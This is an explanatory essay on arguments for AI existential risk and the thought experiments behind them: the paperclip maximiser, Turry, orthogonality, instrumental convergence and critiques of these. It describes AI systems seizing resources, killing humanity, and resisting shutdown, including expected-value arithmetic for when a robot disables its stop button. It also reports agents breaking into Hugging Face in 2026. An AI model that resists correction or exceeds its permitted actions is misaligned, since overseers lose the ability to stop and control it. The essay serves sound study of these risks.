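# Arguing about AI risk without concrete examples of misaligned behaviour

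## Why people ask for an example, and why the examples disappoint

Some AI researchers, philosophers and company heads think that a future artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Most of them picture a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers never had in mind, and that nobody manages to stop in time, rather than a machine that hates people. Misaligned behaviour is the general term for an AI system acting towards a goal that its makers or users did not intend. A trivial example would be a calendar assistant that deletes meetings when someone asks it to resolve the clashes between them.

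Deleted meetings are a far smaller harm than the end of humanity, and AI has never caused a catastrophe on that scale. People who warn about AI therefore have no precedent to cite, as people who warn about pandemics can cite 1918. They have had to argue from general principles and make up examples, which have put off many listeners.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, set aside part of July 2017 to work out how much priority to give the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The doubters he talked to commonly wanted an example of the risk. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (Kaufman, 2017) collects the five he had seen, all by other people.

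The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In Luke Muehlhauser's variant, the machine's goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, so it converts everything within reach into computers and removes the humans who might interfere. Jessica Taylor and three co-authors described a system that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease, where a good plan would rent computers but a bad one would spread robotic laboratories that wreck the biosphere. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours described algorithms with the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer" that design a drug. The drug does prevent cancer and the whole world takes it, but years later a molecular clock inside the compound releases a toxin and kills everyone. This meets the goal because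 dead people do not get cancer, and the algorithms made the drug effective only to ensure that everybody took it.

The longest story, by the blogger Tim Urban, is about Turry, a robot arm that writes "We love our customers" on cards for a 15-person company. Turry improves its own ability to improve. The staff break an industry rule by connecting it to the internet for an hour. A month later, every human being chokes to death, and Turry then covers the planet in neat stacks of handwritten notes.

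Kaufman found them all "kind of silly". No example had ever made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and he was fairly sure that Bostrom had not meant the paperclips to be realistic. He had also heard that 80,000 Hours might be replacing the cancer drug example. He was bothered by how such stories affect an argument. Each one lets a critic ask "but why wouldn't you just ...", for instance, test the drug for longer or request only a thousand paperclips, and the critic is then much less willing to engage with the rest. He thought examples came very easily for other existential risks (dangers to the survival of humanity). That makes sense, because a story about nuclear war uses things that already exist, such as warheads, cities and false alarms, whereas the AI stories centre on a kind of AI that nobody has seen.

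He ended by asking for better ones. Two days later Wei Dai (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)*, passed the request on to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Dai had written a reply himself, and thought the one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who expect disaster, might be of particular interest. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, also recommended Yudkowsky's comment, along with two others. But when Kaufman wrote up his conclusions that September, he didn't use any of the five stories or add a new one.

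### The claims behind the stories

Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, instead used two general statements. One, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was that many things people care about are hard to turn into precise objectives, and that "simple proxies can be 'gamed' by a sophisticated agent". This is close to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a call centre that notices short calls go with satisfied customers might start paying staff for short calls, and staff would soon start hanging up on customers.

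The other statement came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system sets *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program divides a driver's 24 hours between driving, loading and rest, and its score is the number of parcels delivered. The score depends only on driving and loading, and every hour of rest takes an hour away from them, so the highest-scoring plan sets rest to zero. If the owner adds a rule requiring eight hours' rest, the program cuts the next thing that the score leaves out, perhaps time to check the brakes.

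Kaufman describes a game that makes the same point. One player says what the machine should optimise for, and the other shows how single-minded pursuit of exactly that leads to a world nobody wants. This is the best answer to "but why wouldn't you just ...", because the claim is about the whole series of rounds, and a critic who fixes one wording only starts the next round. Still, the game favours the second player, who may imagine an optimiser of unlimited power while the first has to sum up human values in a sentence. Real developers have other options, and Kaufman mentions work on systems that learn their goals from people instead of having them written out by hand. Christiano's worry still applies to some extent, since a learned goal can also be a proxy, but the game as people usually play it doesn't show how often such a proxy would fail, or how badly.

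A bad proxy also falls short of a catastrophe, because somebody notices the exhausted drivers and changes the program. An argument from this example to Turry needs further claims, and Yudkowsky had presented two of them to the economist Bryan Caplan the year before Kaufman's post.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A person's skill at strategy, for example, does not determine whether she spends her life fighting malaria or cornering the market in rare stamps. If the thesis holds, a system with a bad goal will not acquire a better one just by becoming more intelligent.

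An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with many different final goals. A woman who wants to sail round the world and a man who wants to raise four children will both want money first. For an AI system, the equivalents would be staying switched on and gaining resources. The claim that very different systems would converge on these goals is called instrumental convergence. It matters because a system that can achieve its goal better by staying switched on has a reason to resist people who try to correct its mistakes.

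Caplan (2016) answered point by point. In his first answer, he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of the orthogonality statement "sufficiently jargony" that he did not know whether he agreed with it. So a professional academic, given the argument without a story, could not tell what he was being asked to accept. Yudkowsky used a paperclip maximiser to explain instrumental convergence.

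Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) starts its outline of the general argument with another assumption, that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". Her reasons are that goal-directed behaviour is worth money and that training may produce it unintentionally. All five of Kaufman's stories make this assumption.

### Four jobs for an example

Much of the trouble comes from people using the same story for different purposes. They may use it to illustrate a mechanism, prove that something is possible, forecast an event, or provide evidence. A story can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for the others.

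The driver's rota is an illustrative case, an invented example meant to show how a general mechanism works. Readers don't have to believe that any haulage firm will ever run such a program. The example would fail only if the result did not follow from the set-up.

One example is enough to prove that something is possible, provided every step in it could really occur. The Turry story relies on swarms of microscopic assembling machines. If physics or chemistry rules those out, the story proves nothing about what can happen, although it may illustrate a runaway goal just as well. Even a valid example would do little to show that the outcome is likely, since a great many possible things never happen.

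A forecast needs a probability and must account for everything that regulators, engineers and rival companies would do along the way. Here the writer offers a scenario, the field's term for a written-out sequence of events that leads to an outcome and is presented as possible or likely. It is fair to ask why nobody in the scenario shut the AI down.

Evidence for a claim is something we would expect to see more often if the claim were true than if it were false. Invented stories do badly by that standard. Urban could have written about Turry whether or not AI is dangerous, so the story isn't evidence either way. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who granted in 2019 that thought experiments like the paperclip one have "some force" but found it unclear how strong a source of evidence they are. He also found the toy cases hard to map onto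 anything recognisably plausible. The computer scientist Michael Littman was harsher. He told Kaufman in an interview that people worried about AI risk were making deductions that agreed with one another but that nobody had tested against the world, and that this probably wasn't progress, since one couldn't tell whether it was.

Garfinkel's milder view seems closer to right. Someone who tries to word a safe goal and fails ten times has learned something about how hard the wording is, but little about whether an AI will kill anyone.

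One way to do better is to use real events. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs each of thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong with concrete precedents. One reader planned to use it whenever someone asked how an AI could take over. Precedents are evidence that a pattern is real where it occurred, but a critic will be right to ask whether it carries over to machines. Real observations of AI systems can also mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals and relied too heavily on anecdote.

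The cancer drug story is one case where these jobs get mixed up. Someone tells it to show that a stated goal can leave out what people care about most. A listener who works in medicine replies that no regulator would let the whole world take a compound on those terms, that chemists would find the toxin when they analysed the molecule, and that anyone sane would have added "without killing the patients" to the goal. These objections would be strong, perhaps conclusive, if the story were a forecast, but it was meant as an illustration, and its point never depended on a drug company overlooking one toxin. The listener thinks he has refuted the worry about AI, but he has refuted only the story of a drug with a molecular clock.

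The speaker can cheat too. Somebody asks her how an AI could kill everyone, and she tells a vivid story in which a badly worded goal leads to that. When the man from medicine objects, she says the story was only an illustration. But an illustration of a badly worded goal doesn't answer the question of how everyone could die. If she no longer defends the story as something that could happen, she needs to give another explanation of how everyone could die or admit that she has only shown how a goal can go wrong.

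*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The critics write that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that the book never states its premises clearly. An extended metaphor is hard to answer because one first has to guess which objections Yudkowsky and Soares would count as successful.

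### Swapping the details

A detail of an example is essential if the general point would no longer follow without it. All other details are incidental. A reader can test a detail by replacing it with something else and checking whether the point still follows.

If the point of the Turry story is that a very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity, some of its details can change without affecting that point. Turry could sort post instead of writing cards, the company could have 15,000 employees instead of 15, and the poison could be a virus. But the vast gap in ability is essential, because a Turry with the abilities of a competent clerk could not destroy humanity. The story also depends on the staff noticing nothing for a month. It is less clear whether the wording of the goal is essential. Turry's instruction is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly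 as it can. If the instruction were to produce five hundred notes and then stop, the obvious reason for seizing the world's paper would disappear. A defender may say that the machine would still try to make quite sure of its five hundred, but that is a new argument and needs its own support.

Whether a detail is essential also depends on the speaker's point. If the cancer drug example is meant to show only that a goal can leave something out, the delay of several years is unnecessary, because a drug that killed on the first day would show the same thing. If it is meant to show that testing would not catch the fault, the argument depends on the delay, and the doctor's question about chemical analysis matters. "But why wouldn't you just ..." is therefore a good question only when it is about an essential detail, and the critic often cannot know whether a detail is essential until the speaker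 tells him.

Nintil argues that many readers dismiss AI risk because the scenarios rely on advanced nanotechnology, machines that rapidly redesign themselves, or an ability to talk anyone into anything. To test whether the risk depends on these, the essay removes them all and keeps speed, perfect memory and better planning. It concludes that plenty of risk remains, which would make the science fiction unnecessary to the argument. But the essay also assumes that the system's makers gave it the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. That is a fair way to study whether an AI could win a fight with humanity, but it leaves open whether an AI with an innocent goal would start one.

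Even incidental details affect who listens. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* says the book somehow makes risk from superintelligence "not sound weird" while keeping all the weird parts. The book includes funny anecdotes and cute vignettes about hypothetical robots, and the reviewer could imagine his mother nodding along.

Believers tend to overlook that swapping examples has a limit. A speaker may replace nanotechnology with an engineered virus when a chemist objects, and the virus with an attack on power grids when an epidemiologist objects. Each swap is legitimate by itself, but at least one route must work for the argument to hold. If every replacement fails under expert scrutiny, the failures begin to count against the claim that a route exists.

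### Too vague or too detailed

People have kept asking for examples since 2017. In *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes*, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), clifford.banes (2024) said he was sympathetic to the cause but could not picture what a catastrophe would look like. He called the lack of vivid, concrete examples "a major barrier" and asked for cases of about 500 words in which the AI was powerful but somewhat limited, so that sceptics might believe them.

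Vague and detailed answers both tend to disappoint. *We will be around in 30 years*, a sceptic's post from within the LessWrong community, lists two answers its author hears on asking how an AI would kill everyone. One is nanobots or biotechnology, with no believable description of how it would happen. The other is that we don't know the specifics, but the AI will think of a plan that we can't. A vague answer sounds empty, while a detailed one gives the critic something to refute and can suggest a false remedy. For example, a reader of a story about hacked servers may conclude that better-protected servers would solve the problem.

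Adding detail can also make a story less likely to be true. By the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true can never be higher than the probability of either one alone. Suppose a writer adds five independent details to a story and each is 80% likely to be true, which is generous for guesses about the future. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 33% chance that all five are true, so the story is probably false even though each detail is probably true. The probability falls less when the details make each other more likely (a company that breaks one safety rule is more likely to break another), but adding a detail can never raise it. Even so, a vivid story tends to feel more believable than a bare one. Nintil quotes a LessWrong commenter who called the nanotechnology in AI stories a "burdensome detail", one that the argument did not need and that could only make the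 story less likely.

The rule applies to forecasts. An illustration can be wildly improbable without that doing any harm, so it matters a lot that the speaker says whether she is offering a forecast or an illustration.

Someone who believes in the danger has a good reply even about forecasts. The rule lowers the chance of one exact story, but the worry is about disaster, which many different stories could end in. If ten independent routes lead to disaster and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or roughly 40%. Showing that each route is unlikely therefore does little to show that disaster is unlikely.

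The weak point in this reply is its assumption that the routes are independent. The AI stories differ in details such as poisons and factories, but they all require that someone builds a capable enough system, that it ends up with a bad goal, and that people fail to stop it. If the chance of all three claims holding is 10%, the total is at most 10%, however many routes there are. A sceptic does better to challenge these shared claims than details such as nanobots, and a believer who wants to persuade others has to defend the same claims.

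People no longer need to invent examples of misaligned behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. The dispute is now over what such incidents show about the risk of catastrophe.

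## The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser, the best known of the five stories that Kaufman found silly, began as two short passages in a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom listed ways in which a superintelligence would differ from other inventions, and warned readers against picturing it as a kind of person. He wrote that humans rarely make willing slaves, but a machine could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel. Its only goal could also be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it could resist any attempt to change that goal. He used the paperclip example to show that a machine's motives need not resemble ours.

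He returned to paperclips when discussing how the people who build a superintelligence might fail to give it a kind goal. They might build it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals, and end up with a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. A subtler failure would be a world that looks desirable to us today but has permanently lost things that human flourishing depends on. Still, he thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could then protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

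Nobody in the paper owns a paperclip factory, and nobody asks for paperclips.

### Two versions of the mistake

Yudkowsky believes he used the example first. "As far as I know, it's me", he told the podcaster Sam Harris in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a transcript from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, though he added that it could still be Bostrom. The oldest use anyone seems to have found is an email Yudkowsky sent in March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it earlier, so the dates don't settle who was first. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom with the first description, while the current entry, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention.

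Yudkowsky told Harris that he had used the paperclip maximiser to answer someone who thought humans had no business constraining things smarter than themselves, since whatever such beings created would be worthwhile. He replied that a powerful AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", a more or less accidental rule for scoring outcomes. The highest score might go to a universe full of tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. He thinks people distorted this as they passed it on, until it became the story of a factory whose AI takes over the universe. He said the first general AI will come from a research laboratory, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that they would ask for something sensible and get a machine that pursued a different goal.

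In his 2003 email, he mentions a machine devoted to making endless paperclips only in passing, and doesn't explain how the machine got that goal. The email is therefore not evidence for or against his later account.

Researchers call the two kinds of mistake outer and inner alignment failure. In an outer failure, people give the system the wrong goal and it pursues exactly that goal. The delivery program that cut a driver's rest to zero is an example. In an inner failure, the goal people chose may be good, but the process that builds the system gives it a different one. Human appetite is a rough parallel. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet things, because the calories in sweet food helped them survive and have children. Their descendants like sweetness for its own sake, and buy sweet drinks that contain no calories.

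The difference affects which objections work. Someone who asks why the factory owner didn't request only a thousand paperclips has found a real flaw in the order, but a better order doesn't help if the system never adopts the goal in it. Developers would then need a way to check which goal the system had acquired, or to train it to acquire the intended one. Bostrom's sentence about a mistake in designing a goal system is closer to describing an outer failure, although he leaves open what the programmers were trying to achieve.

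### The argument in four premises

Without its characters, the story comes down to this:

1. An AI system has a final goal with no upper limit, so that more paperclips are always better.
2. Its abilities are so far above human ones that people cannot stop it.
3. Staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged all help it to make more paperclips, so it pursues these instrumental goals.
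4. Its goal gives no weight to people, so harm to them never counts as a cost.

If all four hold, the system will take the materials and energy that people need to live, and stop them from interfering. In the exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive.

Different listeners object to different premises. Harris told Yudkowsky about two guests on his podcast. The physicist David Deutsch in effect denied the fourth premise, since he expected AIs to be something like our descendants, with values continuous with ours. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson denied the second, saying he would unplug or shoot an AI that made too many paperclips.

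The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who think that anything clever enough to conquer the world would surely see that paperclips are pointless. Yudkowsky asked Harris to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. We would become very good at making paperclips, and we would go on growing food and doing science, since starving or ignorant people make fewer of them. Yudkowsky then claimed that a machine could want paperclips for their own sake and plan just as well as we would for the money. This seems right as a claim about planning, since the steps that produce the most paperclips are the same whatever the reason for wanting them, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

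People often blur this gap between possible and likely. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, put forward the orthogonality thesis, with some caveats, only as a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that very few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible from the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent system is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. A person of almost any height can play basketball, but professional players are mostly tall because of how teams choose them. In the same way, the goals that real AI systems have will depend on how developers make them. (Some writers try to get from possible to likely by arguing that most possible goals are harmful, an argument that belongs with the formal models.)

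The first premise is also less simple than it looks, because a limit on the number of paperclips doesn't by itself limit what the machine does. In a later version of Bostrom's story, the AI's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, then starts to recount because it can never be completely certain of the total, and eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

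Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake after the first count, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. It falls to 0.1%, then 0.01%, then 0.001%, but never to zero. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the chance of having exactly a million paperclips will always choose another recount over stopping. Now suppose its goal also subtracts 0.05 percentage points for each recount. The first recount gains 0.9 points and the second 0.09, so both are worth doing. The third would gain only 0.009, so the machine stops after two.

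The first premise should therefore cover any goal that includes something that can always be increased, even if it is only certainty that the goal has been met, and includes no reason against increasing it. A defender of the story can't assume that every modest goal is like this, and has to explain why a real system's goal would leave out the downsides of continuing.

### Which details matter

The choice of paperclips is mostly incidental. According to LessWrong's entry, they make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. The entry gives other goals that would work as well. A machine that had to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn all available matter into computers, and one that had to increase the number of smiles might rearrange human faces. But Yudkowsky's original reply depends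 on the product being worthless. If the molecules were replaced by an alien art form that we would love once we understood it, the man who trusted smarter beings to create something worthwhile would have been right.

The paperclip maximiser story doesn't need the factory owner. He only makes the disaster look like the result of one man's stupidity, so listeners conclude that a smarter owner would prevent it.

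Whether the argument needs a single machine is less clear. A thousand copies with the same goal would do as much damage as the original, and Bostrom expected artificial minds to be easy to copy. Machines with different goals might restrain each other. If some of them cared about people and were strong enough to protect them, the conclusion would no longer follow. If none of them cared, people could still lose everything while the machines fought over resources. The essential detail is therefore that no human or machine is both willing and able to defend people. A single machine without rivals is the simplest case of this, and Bostrom called it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have none.

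Critics attack the sudden jump in ability more than any other detail. Bostrom suggested only that the step from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The four premises don't depend on the jump, because they describe a machine that is already powerful, and the result would be the same if it had taken fifty years to become so. LessWrong's entry includes a version without rapid self-improvement, in which society has handed so much over to machines that an AI of fairly ordinary ability can take control with one narrow trick. The jump matters when judging how likely the story is, because it explains why nobody noticed the bad goal in time, and a believer who leaves it out needs a different explanation.

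### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, then an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made the most useful early criticism of the story in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London. In his retelling, a poor factory owner finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep, with a slot for entering a goal. The owner writes "maximize paperclip production" and feeds it in. Garfinkel gave three reasons why he found this hard to match to anything that looked realistic.

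In the paperclip story, one system quickly leaps far ahead of every other system and every human. Garfinkel didn't think it was clear that we should expect such leaps. In a later interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he described a more gradual alternative. AI systems take over more tasks each year, so the first system able to do everything a person can do arrives in a world already full of very capable systems. By then, people would probably have seen smaller failures of the same kind, a valuable warning that is missing from the paperclip story. He didn't claim that this solves the problem, and gave climate change as an example of a danger that people saw coming and still haven't dealt with properly.

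The tale also gets the order wrong. The owner receives a finished mind and then gives it a goal, whereas in machine learning developers usually specify a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as they direct its behaviour. A system that started to want paperclips would then do so while it was still weak, and its developers could correct it. This is a very good objection to the idea of adding a goal to a finished mind. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's version, in which the odd goal arises during development. In that version, developers could correct the goal only if they recognised it from the system's behaviour.

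Garfinkel's last objection was to the story's emphasis on how hard it is to state human preferences precisely. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter either, but developers have trained systems to do both. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why human preferences should be so much harder.

The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from being moved by it. Yudkowsky told Harris that a machine could know everything about what is good "and still make paperclips". In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. Chess and suicide chess have nearly the same rules but opposite aims, so a player can know exactly how the pieces move without knowing which game she ought to be trying to win. A superintelligence might therefore understand that its makers would hate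 to become paperclips, and use that knowledge mainly to predict when they will try to stop it.

The reply is correct, and it refutes the idea that a machine must be safe if it is clever enough to understand us. But it answers only part of what Garfinkel said. The helicopter system's trainers rewarded it for flying well, so it learned to fly well and not only to recognise good flying. If training can produce nuanced behaviour in a helicopter, it may also be able to produce nuanced behaviour towards people. It remains in dispute whether that behaviour would last in situations the training never covered, such as having the power to ignore everyone, and neither the helicopter nor the paperclip example does much to settle this.

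Garfinkel told his audience that he wasn't a technical researcher and that he didn't mean any of his concerns to be decisive. He still rated work on AI safety and governance well above most other ways of trying to improve the far future.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) later raised a more basic objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, that the argument isn't logically valid. They reduced it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, and an argument is invalid if a key word changes meaning between its premises. For example, a man may be fit to stand trial, and fit people can run marathons,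 but it doesn't follow that he can run a marathon.

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, which is why we expect such a machine to escape our control. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They then try using one meaning in both premises. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that this was a waste of a life. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, knows nothing about the world beyond the board, and they ask how such a program would ever act outside the game.

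In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no aspect of intelligence, including the ability to reason about ethics, that wouldn't serve some goal. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asked what standard it would use to judge that goal.

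A paperclip maximiser might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge this by its present goal, so "better" would mean "leads to more paperclips". Keeping its present goal would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser would not change it. Bostrom used the same argument in 2003 to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that a true friend doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to get rid of its friendliness deliberately.

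A paperclip maximiser can sometimes have reason to give up its goal. Häggström describes a stronger AI that captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find, unless the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and look after a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips than refusing, so the maximiser changes its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to argue against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't count against the weaker form, which requires only some environment where each combination is possible.

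Müller and Cannon also complained that defenders of the argument let the machine have some thoughts and not others. A machine built to win at Go can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently can't consider that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answered that it can consider both. If someone told it that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, it could reply "Yes, but so what", because it cares about winning at Go.

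He admits that this fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he lowers the probability of disaster somewhat. Even if they are all true, we might not be safe. If pleasure were the only good, as Bostrom once considered, a morally perfect machine might have reason to turn human beings into matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

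Häggström's argument is logically stronger. Reflection needs a standard, and intelligence alone doesn't supply a humane one. In a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, their side also granted that the argument might not need the premise that superintelligence is definitely out of control, and that it would then have "a different shape". A machine poses a risk if it could get out of control.

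But Häggström's victory is limited, because his argument assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximiser couldn't rise above paperclips and see that some other goal was worthier. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer was a bit circular because it relied on that assumption. Bostrom had limited his own argument to minds with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and said that it need not apply to humans, whose desires compete and change. Whether the argument applies to real AI systems therefore depends largely on whether they are more like the maximiser or more like us.

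*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) answers that intelligence and values can't be fully separated, and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" for assuming that they can. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence comes with values built in. This may well be true of organisms, but it isn't very reassuring about machines, because the values that come with intelligence need not include concern for human beings.

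### Language models are not maximisers

Language models have since become a much better example for Garfinkel's argument than helicopters. These systems, which power today's chatbots, first learn to imitate enormous amounts of human writing. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that systems made this way will tend to pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning. On their account, the older theory predicts that better reasoning comes with a stronger tendency to maximise something, but the models had become excellent reasoners and didn't seem to be maximising anything. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine one fetching paperclips for a user and then consuming the world to recount them.

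They also question the instrumental goals. They cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in the claim that different systems would converge on such goals but thought the claim that catastrophe is the default result was vastly overstated. Salib himself had argued that an AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor because, like human developers of AI, it couldn't be sure that the system it built would share its goals.

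Yet Salib and Goldstein don't conclude that AI is safe. Newer "reasoning" models have a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned to play in ways that strike people as alien. If the human-like goals came from imitation, they may drift as developers rely more on optimisation.

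Their other worry applies even if the goals don't drift. Humans have human goals, and they still fight wars over scarce resources. Humans and capable AIs could end up in the same position, each deciding whether to cooperate or attack based on what it expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AIs some basic legal rights, to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that peaceful cooperation is a real option for them.

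If they are right about language models, the premise of a goal with no upper limit is weakened most, at least for systems that mainly imitate people. The premise that the system has no concern for people is also weaker, although the history of war shows that human-like concern protects people unevenly. The premise about ability far above the human level is unaffected, because a system that imitates people at the start of training could still surpass them later. The premise about instrumental goals still holds in a milder form. People with ordinary aims want money and want to stay alive, and an AI with ordinary aims could want the equivalents without wanting the whole planet. That could be enough for the kind of conflict that Salib and Goldstein fear.

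## The robot that will not be switched off before it has made tea

Neil deGrasse Tyson's answer to the paperclip maximiser was to unplug it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing similarly imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machine lets people reach the switch. In *AI "stop button" problem*, a Computerphile video on YouTube, Miles (2017) used a robot fetching tea to explain why a machine might stop them.

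Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research to the general public, told a story about a robot whose goal is to fetch its owner a cup of tea. A baby is in its path, but the goal doesn't mention babies, so the robot keeps going and the owner rushes to press the stop button. According to Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a summary of Miles's video, the robot would fight to keep him from pressing it, because it can't deliver tea once it is off. Miles used the story to introduce corrigibility, which means being open to correction. A corrigible robot would let its owner switch it off or change its goal.

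Stuart Russell had already made the point in 2016 with his slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His version has no baby. The baby shows a separate fault, that the goal leaves out something people care about, just as the delivery program's score left out the driver's rest. It also gives the owner an urgent reason to press the button, but the robot would have a motive to resist even if he were switching it off only because it was noisy.

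### What the robot gains by disabling the button

Suppose tea is worth 1 to the robot and no tea is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that the owner will press the off button before the tea arrives. If the robot leaves the button alone, it delivers the tea 70% of the time, so this choice is worth 0.7. If it disables the button first, it is sure to deliver the tea, but the time and effort take 0.05 off the value, leaving 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so a robot that picks the choice with the higher value disables the button.

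Although nobody has given this robot a fear of death, it resists being switched off so that it can make the tea, which is also why it would refill an empty kettle.

The robot gains from disabling the button only if the loss it expects from a press is greater than what it would lose by disabling the button. With these numbers, the chance of a press must be more than 5%. If the chance is 2%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.98 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone. Russell therefore overstated his case when he told *Vanity Fair* that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered".

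The threshold isn't very comforting, though, because a cleverer robot will probably find easier ways to disable a button. If disabling it lowered the value of the outcome by only 0.001, the robot would act on a 2% risk of being switched off. The chance of a press is also highest when the robot is about to do something terrible. If a baby is in its path and the owner is already running to the button, that chance might be 0.95, and leaving the button alone would be worth only 0.05. So a robot could leave its button alone on ordinary days but try to stop its owner from using it in an emergency.

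Whether the story involves tea, coffee or a baby, the robot resists being switched off because it has a fixed goal that gives no value to being off, knows about the button, and can prevent its use without too much effort. Most attempts to repair the story change one of these conditions.

### Rewarding the press, or hiding the button

The owner could make the robot value being off at 1, the same as tea. The robot would then lose nothing when he pressed the button. But if making tea took a little effort, say 0.02, and pressing its own button took none, tea would be worth 0.98 to the robot and switching itself off would be worth 1. The robot would therefore switch itself off at once instead of making tea.

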